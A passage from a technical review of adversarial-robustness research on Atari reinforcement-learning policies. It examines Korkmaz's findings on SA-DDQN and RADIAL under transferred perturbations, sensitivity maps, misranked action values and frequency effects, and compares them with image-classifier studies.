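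|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The noise had almost no effect, but the transferred disturbances seriously damaged performance in all three games. An attacker who cannot inspect an SA-DDQN policy can therefore still find disturbances that harm it. The transfer across games suggests that networks trained on different games share some sensitivities. In RoadRunner, the disturbance from another game did more harm than the one from RoadRunner itself.

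These results do not refute SA-DDQN's guarantee. The SA-DDQN policy that Oikarinen and colleagues certified in Pong cannot lose points to any disturbance of one grey level. An impact of 1.0 in Pong must therefore come from a larger disturbance, or from a policy without that certification. The 2024 paper does not give the size of the disturbances alongside these results, so a reader cannot tell whether SA-DDQN failed at a strength it should have withstood or at one far outside its training.

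The 2024 summary also gives no vanilla baseline for the transfer results. These results show that SA-DDQN is vulnerable to some attacks made without access to the policy, but a claim that adversarial training increased this vulnerability would require knowing the impact of equally large disturbances on vanilla policies. Only the 2023 plots in the paper compare the returns of vanilla and adversarially trained policies under the same change.

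A brief search found no independent replication of the 2023 comparison, and no published rebuttal of either it or the 2024 paper, though some may exist. The brightness result has appeared in several papers by one author, apparently based on closely related experiments. It would be easy to check, because other groups have used the released SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies, and adding a constant to each pixel takes one line of code.

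## What probes of the trained policies show

The Atari scores show how much each policy's score drops under natural changes, but not why. Other studies look for causes inside the policies by testing which parts of the image change their decisions and how accurately they estimate the value of actions they don't choose. Korkmaz is the sole author of all the studies described here, and most of them average over ten games, so they are not an independent check on the brightness result.

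### Perturbations that transfer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tests on six Atari games whether a pattern computed from one policy also harms a policy trained on a different game. If it does, the weakness probably isn't peculiar to one network. The experiment computes a harmful pattern from a single random frame and adds it, unchanged, to every frame of a later game. The pattern counts as a high-sensitivity direction only if random noise of the same Euclidean length leaves the return almost unchanged, a control that the 2023 definition lacks.

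The table gives the impact on vanilla policies when an elastic-net attack, which favours changes to few pixels, produced the pattern.

| Pattern added | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pattern for each frame | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| One fixed pattern, same game | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
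| One fixed pattern, another game | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

In every game except TimePilot, a fixed pattern did at least as much harm as a new one computed for each frame. Korkmaz explains that in JamesBond the fixed pattern keeps pushing the policy towards one action, which stops it jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the changing patterns push it towards a different action each time. This may matter for natural changes too, because a brightness shift also alters every frame in the same way.

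How well a pattern transfers between games depends on how it is computed. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, patterns from another game had an impact of 0.919 in RoadRunner and 0.966 in Pong, but at most 0.036 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, which is no more than noise.

A simple linear model can explain transfer between frames of the same game. Suppose a network scores each action by a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights for "left" form a vector of length 1 at right angles to those for the other actions. Adding 0.6 times this vector to any frame raises the score of "left" by 0.6 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The policy then switches to "left" wherever "left" trailed the top action by less than 0.6. A random pattern of the same length on an 84 by 84 frame would typically change the score by 0.6/84, or about 0.007. Korkmaz states a more general version of this result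 for linear policies. The trained networks behaved somewhat like this. A single action received 71 per cent of the changed decisions in CrazyClimber and 38 per cent in BankHeist, but only 19 per cent in TimePilot.

Transfer between games needs a further explanation, because the two networks have different weights. Korkmaz attributes it to the environment. All the games come from one console, so their screens may share fine patterns that help a network predict reward but are easily disturbed by a small change. Alternatively, networks with the same layers may react strongly to the same patterns, whatever they were trained on. Korkmaz reports consistent results across variants of DQN, which favours the environmental explanation. But such variants often keep the same early image-processing layers, as in the dueling design, which changes only the later ones.

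Three experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Train networks of very different designs on one game. If patterns still transfer between them, the architecture is not the cause.
- Compute a pattern from an untrained network with random weights. If it ruins trained policies, the architecture is enough to explain the transfer.
- Train the same architecture on mirrored screens. A pattern that depends on the screen's content should now do harm only when it is mirrored too, whereas one that depends on the layers should still work unmirrored.

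### Transfer to adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz's 2024 summary gives no vanilla baseline for its SA-DDQN transfer results, but figures in the 2022 paper can serve as a rough one.

| Impact on | RoadRunner | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern from the same game** | | | |
| SA-DDQN | 0.397 | 1.000 | 0.758 |
| Vanilla, elastic-net attack | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.764 |
| Vanilla, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.649 | 1.000 | 0.118 |
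| **Pattern from another game** | | | |
| SA-DDQN | 0.546 | 0.659 | 0.241 |
| Vanilla, elastic-net attack | 0.816 | 0.946 | 0.496 |
| Vanilla, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.022 |

Korkmaz does not state which attack produced the SA-DDQN figures. If it was the elastic-net attack, SA-DDQN never lost more performance than the vanilla policy and usually lost much less. If it was the Carlini-Wagner attack, SA-DDQN did worse in BankHeist and the same or better in the other two games. The same-game rows are also biased in SA-DDQN's favour, because it was tested on patterns computed from a different network, while the vanilla policy was tested on patterns computed from itself. The figures suggest that adversarial training reduced the shared weakness without removing it, and they give little reason to think it made the weakness worse.

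The size limit applies to a pattern's Euclidean length, not to the change in each pixel, so the pattern that made SA-DDQN lose every point in Pong may have been far outside the certified ball. For example, changing about 70 pixels by ten levels each gives the same Euclidean length as changing every pixel by one level.

### Maps of sensitive pixels

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RA-NLD (robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions) that summarises a policy's sensitivity in one image. For each frame $s_i$, it computes the gradient $g_i$ of the same cost that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector uses, $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s')$, at $s' = s_i$. This is the direction in which the policy's confidence in its preferred action falls fastest. It then combines the gradients from $n$ frames into a matrix:

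$$M(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The principal direction $\mathcal{G}_S$ is the unit vector $z$ that maximises $z^{\top} M(S) z$, the average squared slope along $z$. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Suppose the screen has two pixels and two frames give gradients of (3, 1) and (3, -1). The average squared slope is 9 along the first pixel and 1 along the second, so the principal direction is (1, 0) and only the first pixel is lit in the picture.

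Korkmaz applied the method to vanilla and SA-DDQN policies in BankHeist, Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. In the pictures, SA-DDQN's sensitivity is more concentrated than that of the vanilla policies and falls on different pixels. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training moves sensitivity rather than eliminating it.

The pictures show where a policy is most sensitive, but not how sensitive it is. The principal direction always has length 1, so a network with gradients a hundred times smaller could produce an identical picture. Long gradients also dominate the average, because each frame is weighted by its gradient's squared length. If 999 frames have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 40, that one frame contributes 1,600 to the sum and the rest contribute 999. A picture could therefore look concentrated because it mostly reflects a few frames.

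Korkmaz also defines a number for comparing two maps, the feature correlation quotient:

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{\mathcal{G}_{S'}^{\top} M(S)\, \mathcal{G}_{S'}}{\mathcal{G}_S^{\top} M(S)\, \mathcal{G}_S}$$

The quotient is 1 if the principal direction from frames $S'$ captures as much sensitivity in frames $S$ as their own principal direction does, and 0 if it captures none. The paper uses it to compare disturbed and undisturbed runs, but not to compare SA-DDQN with vanilla training, so the claim that sensitivity moved is based on comparing pictures by eye. Even two undisturbed runs in Pong had a quotient of only 0.493, against 0.992 in Freeway. The paper also doesn't compare two separately trained vanilla networks in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the movement comes from adversarial training and how much from retraining.

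The 2022 and 2024 conclusions are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 paper concludes that vanilla and adversarially trained policies "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions", while the 2024 paper describes the unstable directions of adversarially trained policies as disjoint. Both sets of results could be correct if a pattern aimed at the vanilla policy's most sensitive direction still does some harm along one of SA-DDQN's less sensitive directions. The results would then support neither "exact same" nor "disjoint". Computing $\Lambda$ between the two policies on the same frames would test directly whether they share these directions.

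### Counting the pixels

An earlier study puts numbers on the concentration. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded the loss in value if the policy switched to another action:

$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a')$$

Here $a^*$ is the action chosen on the original frame and $a'$ is the action chosen after blacking out pixel $(i,j)$. The value is zero if the two actions are the same. The study then divides the sum of the map's absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $n$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so squaring it gives a rough count of the pixels that matter.

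| Game | Ratio, vanilla | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Pixel count, vanilla | Pixel count, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

The difference is large in all four games, but it is not necessarily a defect. If adversarial training leaves only a few pixels able to change the action by themselves, the map will be more concentrated even if total sensitivity has fallen. Also, setting a pixel to zero can change it by a hundred grey levels or more, so the test does not measure sensitivity within the ball.

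A second map in the same study compares action probabilities before and after the change, and shows almost no difference in concentration between the two kinds of policy. For both, the ratio is close to 84, the maximum for 7,056 pixels. This is weak evidence against the first map, because the second map uses cross-entropy, which is above zero even when a pixel has no effect. This constant background probably hides any differences.

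In BankHeist, Korkmaz found that both policies were sensitive in nearly the same region, with a similar pattern around the fuel gauge. Sensitivity there makes sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. SA-DDQN's pattern was shifted by three pixels along one axis and six along the other. This shift could arise if the two policies received differently cropped screens, so anyone comparing maps should first check that the inputs line up.

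Some sensitivity also remained inside the perturbation ball. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, Korkmaz found changes of less than one grey level that altered SA-DDQN's choice of action, and described this as overcoming the certified defence. For RoadRunner, at least, the result is compatible with the certificates that Oikarinen and colleagues computed, because about 40 per cent of SA-DDQN's actions in that game had no certificate.

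### Jumps in sensitivity over time

Korkmaz (2024) also recorded the squared length of the gradient frame by frame in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more for SA-DDQN, with high peaks, than for the vanilla policy. In the text, Korkmaz makes no such claim for Pong and gives no variances. The plotted values are standardised, so they show how uneven each policy's sensitivity is but not which policy is more sensitive overall.

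Peaks can appear even if the Q-values respond to pixels equally strongly in every frame. RA-NLD turns Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, whose temperature $T$ sets how sharply it favours the top action. With two actions separated by a gap $G$, the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{G/T}}$$

This factor is 0.5 when the actions tie and about 0.018 when the gap is $4T$, so the squared gradient is about 770 times larger at the tie. A policy with large gaps in most frames and near-ties in a few will therefore show tall peaks. SA-DDQN rewards large gaps, so we expect it to produce this pattern. The peaks are dangerous only if they fall on frames where the choice of action matters, which could be checked by measuring how much return a wrong action loses at each peak.

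### Wrong values for the actions not taken

SA-DDQN's penalty protects the top-ranked action and does not require the other values to be accurate. Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, is a convenient example because it has only three actions. Suppose the true and learned values at one frame are as follows:

| Action | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 2.0 |
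| Stay | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Down | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The policy correctly moves up, so no fault appears in its score. If something forces it to take its second choice, it moves down and loses 0.5, although staying, which it ranks last, would have lost only 0.2.

Such errors can persist because the DQN target uses only the highest value at the next state. They matter if a fault or safety rule blocks the preferred action, if someone uses the values for planning, or if a disturbed image changes which action the policy chooses. They could also affect RADIAL and WocaR during training, since both weight their penalties by differences between Q-values.

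*Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested for this by forcing DDQN and SA-DDQN policies to take their second-ranked action in a random share of frames. SA-DDQN lost more performance. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) extended the test to the lowest-ranked action and averaged the loss over all shares of frames from 0 to 1. The loss uses the same scale as the impact score.

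| Forced action | Policy | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-ranked | Vanilla | 0.191 | 0.247 | 0.302 |
| Second-ranked | Adversarially trained | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.351 |
| Lowest-ranked | Vanilla | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.311 |
| Lowest-ranked | Adversarially trained | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.241 |

In all three games, forcing the adversarially trained policy (apparently SA-DDQN) to take its second choice did more harm than forcing it to take its last, so it had ranked the two actions in the wrong order. The vanilla policy ranked them correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but its difference of 0.009 in Freeway is too small to distinguish from chance. The adversarially trained policy's reversal in all three games suggests a systematic cause. Korkmaz describes that policy's values as random, but random values should make the two forced actions about equally harmful.

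The 2026 paper constructs an example with two states and three actions. Suppose the true values in one state are 1 for the best action, 0.10 for the second-best and 0.09 for the third. The penalty falls if the network instead estimates them at 1.10, 0.090 and 0.099. The best action still ranks first, but its value is too high and the other two have swapped ranks. With an attack radius of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty over both states falls by about 0.17, while the prediction error rises by less than 0.01. Training would therefore move the network towards the wrong values. Korkmaz gives the general proof in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*.

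But the proof leaves out part of SA-DDQN's penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the penalty stops falling once the best action leads by a margin $c$ throughout the ball. In this example, the best action already leads by about 0.76 with the true values, so for any $c$ below that, the full penalty would not push those values to change. The mechanism could still work in states where the lead is smaller than $c$. Comparing the rankings in those states with the rankings elsewhere would test this.

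Korkmaz reports the same pattern for RADIAL as for SA-DDQN. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, the RADIAL policy lost more than the vanilla-trained policy when forced to take its second-choice action. The main paper reports similar results for Optimal Robust Policy (ORP), a 2024 method by Li and colleagues that trains on the largest prediction error in the ball. ORP's loss does not explicitly lower the values of rival actions, so the constructed example doesn't obviously explain its results.

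Korkmaz also found that adversarially trained policies assign higher values to their best actions than vanilla policies do, despite earning similar scores, and concluded that they overestimate these values. Comparing each policy's values with the discounted return it collects would be a more direct test, since the vanilla values could be wrong too.

### Causes or side effects

A wrong ranking could make natural changes more harmful. If a brighter screen makes a policy switch to its second choice, a vanilla policy may pick a decent action and SA-DDQN a bad one. But the ranking at the original frame does not explain why a shift of a few grey levels changes SA-DDQN's choice at all. SA-DDQN also kept almost all of its score under blur in BankHeist, where its ranking was wrong, so a poor ranking does little harm as long as the top action stays the same.

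The sensitivity maps have a similar problem. In Pong, compression artefacts left the RA-NLD quotient at 0.493, the same as between two undisturbed runs, yet compression lowered the vanilla policy's score by 96 per cent in the 2023 comparison. If the two studies used the same settings, a policy can fail almost completely while its principal sensitive direction changes no more than it does between undisturbed runs.

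RA-NLD could still test the brightness result directly. Let $u$ be a vector with 1/84 in every entry, which is a uniform brightness shift of length 1. Then $u^{\top} M(S)\, u$ is the policy's average squared slope along brightness. Dividing it by the average squared slope over all pixel directions would show whether SA-DDQN is more sensitive to brightness than to other changes on average. RA-NLD already produces $M(S)$, but the result would describe only small shifts.

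Showing that the wrong rankings cause the collapse would require changing them while leaving the networks' other properties alone. One could train several SA-DDQN networks with an extra loss term that keeps the lower-ranked values accurate, then repeat the brightness test. If they still collapsed at the same shift, the wrong rankings would be a side effect of adversarial training and not the cause of the collapse.

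## Frequency and competing kinds of robustness: evidence from images

Korkmaz explains the brightness result by proposing that adversarial training makes a policy less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to coarse changes. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where the experiments are larger and better controlled. That research supports the explanation for fog and loss of contrast, but it does not predict a collapse on slightly brighter screens.

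### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, which differ in how many cycles fit across and down the picture. A uniform brightness change has no cycles in either direction, so its spatial frequency is zero. A checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible frequency, with 42 cycles each way on an 84 by 84 frame. Korkmaz (2023) uses the Fourier transform to measure the strength of each wave in a disturbed frame $\hat{s}$, then adds up the energy at each frequency level $f$:

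$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \frac{1}{IJ} \sum_{x=0}^{I-1} \sum_{y=0}^{J-1} \hat{s}(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ux/I + vy/J)}, \qquad \mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max(|u|,|v|) = f} |\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2$$

Here $I$ and $J$ are the dimensions of the frame in pixels, and $u$ and $v$ count cycles in the two directions. On a grey screen with every pixel at 87, $\mathcal{E}(0)$ is 87² = 7,569 and the energy at all other levels is zero. Raising every pixel by 10 increases $\mathcal{E}(0)$ to 9,409 and changes nothing else. Adding a checkerboard that alternates between +1 and -1 leaves $\mathcal{E}(0)$ unchanged and raises $\mathcal{E}(42)$ from 0 to 1.

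That checkerboard and a uniform shift of one level both lie inside the perturbation ball used to train SA-DDQN and RADIAL, so the ball doesn't favour fine patterns. If attacks on vanilla networks consist mostly of fine patterns, it is because those networks respond more strongly to such patterns.

In the game Riverraid, Korkmaz found that the Carlini-Wagner attack added energy at high frequencies, while compression artefacts removed it. Changing the brightness and contrast or applying a perspective transform reduced energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that natural changes cover more of the spectrum than attacks do. This analysis describes the disturbed images but does not measure how SA-DDQN or RADIAL policies respond to each frequency.

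The brightness and contrast change also affects high frequencies. Multiplying the contrast by 2.4, as in the Riverraid setting, multiplies the energy of every wave except the uniform one by 5.76, as long as no pixels are clipped to black or white. The energy measure also ignores where a pattern lies. If a picture moves sideways and the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other, $\mathcal{E}(f)$ stays the same at every level.

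Taking the transform of the difference between the two images avoids this problem. For a shift of one pixel, the difference is about 7 per cent as strong as the original wave when the wave has one cycle across the frame, and twice as strong when it has 42 cycles. By this measure, a small shift mostly disturbs fine detail.

### The frequencies of attacks on policies

An earlier study by Korkmaz (2021), which also counted sensitive pixels, compared the smallest harmful changes that the Carlini-Wagner attack found for vanilla and SA-DDQN policies. These changes were all below one grey level per pixel. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that worked on SA-DDQN had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on the vanilla policy. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency changes.

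The result could also mean that SA-DDQN had become less sensitive to high frequencies and no more sensitive to low ones. Suppose a linear policy's action gap falls by 10 for each unit of a fine pattern and by 1 for each unit of a coarse pattern of the same length. The shortest change that closes the gap follows the gradient, so the coarse pattern makes up 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent, of that change's energy. If training cuts the fine slope to 0.5 and leaves the coarse slope at 1, the coarse share rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. Most of the energy is now at low frequencies, even though a coarse change does no more harm than before.

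The frequency comparison also leaves out Pong, the game where the brightness collapse is most likely. There may have been nothing to measure in Pong, since Oikarinen and colleagues certified every action of their SA-DDQN policy in that game against changes of one grey level.

### Heat maps of image classifiers

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested how sensitive CIFAR-10 image classifiers are to coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) patterns. They added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images, always at the same Euclidean length, and plotted the error rate for each frequency as a heat map. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest ones. The same was true of a network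 trained on images with added Gaussian noise.

They also tested random noise restricted to a narrow band around zero frequency. The standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. The typical change per pixel value was at least 37 grey levels, compared with 3.1 to 20 for the Atari brightness shifts.

The results on natural changes mostly fit this pattern. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 67.7 to 82.8 per cent on shot noise (the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light) and from 72.7 to 82.1 per cent on Gaussian blur, both of which mainly affect fine detail. It lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on fog, which mainly changes coarse patterns. Ford and colleagues found a fall of about the same size.

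This agreement isn't independent confirmation. The two papers share two authors, and the scores of their adversarially trained networks agree to within rounding, so they probably tested the same network. Their standard networks differed, scoring 92.2 under changed contrast in Ford and colleagues' paper and 82.3 in Yin and colleagues', while the adversarially trained network scored 77.0 in both. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower the score by about 15 points in the first paper and 5 in the second.

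Yin and colleagues also found a case that frequency does not explain. They trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, as expected, but less resistant to fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.3 per cent, against 74.3 per cent for the standard network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

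Another possible explanation is that fog and reduced contrast both shrink the differences between an object and its background, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may miss the object. This would account for the failure of fog-like noise, which adds patterns without shrinking the existing ones. It would not explain the Atari brightness result, because a uniform shift leaves the differences between pixels unchanged unless some pixels reach black or white.

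### A smaller radius

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to natural changes, above all fog and contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier comparisons used published networks trained at radii too large for this purpose. Their own network, trained with a radius of 8/255, averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy on 15 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly below the 74.5 per cent from standard training. Reducing the radius to 1/255 raised the average to 82.7 per cent. SA-DDQN and RADIAL also use 1/255, so the Atari result is unlikely to be due to a radius that is too large by image-classification standards.

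They also trained networks with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several limits, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | Standard training | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 70.6 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 79.0 |
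| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 73.7 |

Average accuracy is highest at a limit of 0.1, but accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at 0.01 and keeps falling as the limit grows. The gain in average accuracy also depends on the images. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the best limit on Euclidean length raised the average only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent.

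The brightness row matters most for the Atari dispute. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy on brightened images fell by 1.3 points, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by 1.5, from 95.1 to 93.6. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the falls were 7.9 and 9.0 points. In both studies, the drop in accuracy on unmodified images is enough to explain the whole loss on brightened images. Neither study found a collapse like the one Korkmaz reports for brightness.

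Korkmaz questions the use of pixel limits to decide which changes are imperceptible. Kireev and colleagues tested an alternative, training with an approximation of the perceptual distance LPIPS. This method disturbs the activations inside the network as well as the pixels. Average accuracy rose a little further, to 84.1 per cent, but the method did not fix the weakness on fog and contrast, where accuracy was 76.7 and 62.6 per cent, slightly lower than with the Euclidean limit.

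Whether adversarial training appears to help also depends on how researchers average their results. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent but worsened mean corruption error, which divides each error rate by the standard network's and averages the ratios. The error on brightened images rose from 5.1 to 13.0 per cent, which is an increase of only about 8 points but a ratio of 2.55, so it weighs heavily in that average.

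### Frequency in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still find that which corruptions harm a network depends on the frequencies it relies on, even without adversarial training. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes training that starts with low-frequency images and adds fine detail later. The network became more robust to changes in brightness and contrast, and to fog and frost, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions, which is the opposite of the effect of adversarial training.

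*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tests a loss term that encourages a network to use low frequencies. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.3 points, but accuracy on foggy images fell from 70.8 to 68.8 per cent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that fog cut accuracy by as much as 70 per cent on tasks that depend on texture, and that removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy on foggy ones by up to 40 per cent. These results fit the view that relying on coarse, low-frequency patterns makes a network more vulnerable to fog.

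A network can still become robust to both kinds of change. Yin and colleagues trained a network on a varied mix of image transformations, leaving out brightness and contrast operations because the test included them. It scored about 95 per cent on both fog and contrast, well above the standard network. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods for recognising traffic signs in bad weather. Adversarial training against simulated weather performed best overall. Adding such weather to the training images took much less computation, however, and was not significantly worse at the highest severity. Adversarial training can therefore help with natural changes if the adversary searches among those changes. The Atari comparison did not test this kind of adversary.

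### Theorems about competing kinds of robustness

The frequency experiments do not show whether any of these conflicts are unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack must conflict in a simple constructed task. Each example has a label of +1 or -1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of many weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is tiny.

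With $\eta = 0.03$, the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 towards the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign therefore matches the label more than 99 per cent of the time, which is more often than the strong feature does. But an attacker who moves each feature by 0.06 can reverse the mean, making the sign wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is +1 or -1.

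The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy under an attack of size $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99 per cent, the limit on accuracy under attack is 19 per cent. The attack makes 95 per cent of examples look just like ordinary examples of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets such an attacked example right only if it would misclassify the ordinary example it resembles. These misleading ordinary examples make up 5 per cent of the clean data, so a classifier with a total error of 1 per cent can misclassify at most a fifth of them. The limit is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

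*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still treats the conflict between robustness and accuracy as real, and argues for relying on causes of the label that stay predictive when conditions change. But the theorem does not support the brightness result. If the weak features are pixels, darkening the whole image by 0.06 makes the averaging classifier fail on almost every example labelled +1, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy. In this task, adversarial training would therefore make the classifier more robust to changes in brightness.

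Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used nearly the same task to study conflicts between two kinds of attack. They placed the features on a grid, so that a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give $N = 49$. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists small pixel changes, but a shift can hide that feature among the others. A classifier that averages the weak features resists shifts, because their order does not matter, but small pixel changes defeat it. They proved that the average error rate under the two attacks is at least

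$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

for any classifier. Random guessing has an error rate of one half, so when $N$ is large, no classifier can do much better than guessing on both attacks together. The conflict was usually milder on real images. Networks trained against several kinds of attack typically had error rates 5 to 10 points higher than networks trained and tested on a single kind.

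This mechanism could apply to Atari. Korkmaz's pixel counts suggest that SA-DDQN reacts to fewer individual pixels than a vanilla policy, so moving those pixels might harm it more. The shifts in the Atari comparison ruined the vanilla policies too, so testing this would require smaller shifts.

A network can also become too insensitive to changes in an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit. One network was certified to classify 87 per cent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate assumes that no such change alters the right answer. When the researchers altered digits by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human readers on only 12 per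 cent of them, because it kept giving the old answer. They also proved that finding a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself, which limits what any replacement for the pixel norm can achieve.

Excess insensitivity of this kind is unlikely within the perturbation range used for Atari, since changing pixels by one grey level can't add, remove or noticeably move a ball in the game. It is more of a risk for robots whose inputs are positions and speeds, because two states within the same perturbation range may require different actions. A penalty on changing the action would make the policy less likely to distinguish them.

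### From classifiers to policies

Like Korkmaz (2021), Yin and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks have more of their energy at low frequencies, although they studied image classifiers and used a different attack. This suggests that adversarial training affects the image-processing part of a policy much as it affects an image classifier. The size of the effect may still differ. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network responds to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, and Atari screens, with their flat backgrounds and sharp edges, look very different from photographs.

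The Atari results do not closely follow the image pattern either. In the tests of varying strength, Korkmaz reports that vanilla policies were more robust than adversarially trained ones to compression, rotation, and changes in brightness and contrast. Korkmaz classes compression and rotation as high-frequency changes, against which the frequency explanation predicts that adversarial training should help. For image classifiers, compression is one of the changes where adversarial training helped most clearly, raising performance from 79.3 to 90.2 per cent in the work of Kireev and colleagues. Frequency alone therefore cannot explain all four Atari comparisons.

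A small loss of accuracy in a classifier could correspond to a large loss of return in a policy, partly because of feedback. A classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next, whereas in Korkmaz's 2023 tests the action chosen from the disturbed frame determines the next state. Suppose that returning a ball in Pong takes ten correct decisions in a row, and that a disturbance lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99 to 90 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of returning the ball falls from about 90 to 35 per cent. A constant brightness shift could do more harm by causing the same mistake in every frame, or no harm if the policy has time to correct a wrong move before the ball arrives.

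The training data differ too. Standard and adversarially trained classifiers usually learn from the same photographs, whereas a policy learns from the states that its own actions lead to. A robustness penalty changes the policy's behaviour during training, and so changes the screens it learns from. If SA-DDQN settled early on a narrow way of playing Pong, that alone might make it perform badly on unfamiliar screens. Training both kinds of network on one fixed set of recorded games would remove this difference.

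A heat map like those of Yin and colleagues would test the frequency explanation directly on policies. The experiment would add each wave pattern to every frame at several fixed lengths and record the returns of several vanilla, SA-DDQN and RADIAL networks. The centre of the map, at zero frequency, is the brightness test. Also counting changed actions on a fixed set of recorded frames would separate errors in reading the screen from the effects of feedback. If SA-DDQN failed only at the centre, its weakness would be specific to overall brightness. If it failed across the low frequencies but not the high ones, Korkmaz's explanation would be much better supported.

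## The effect on return when nothing is disturbed

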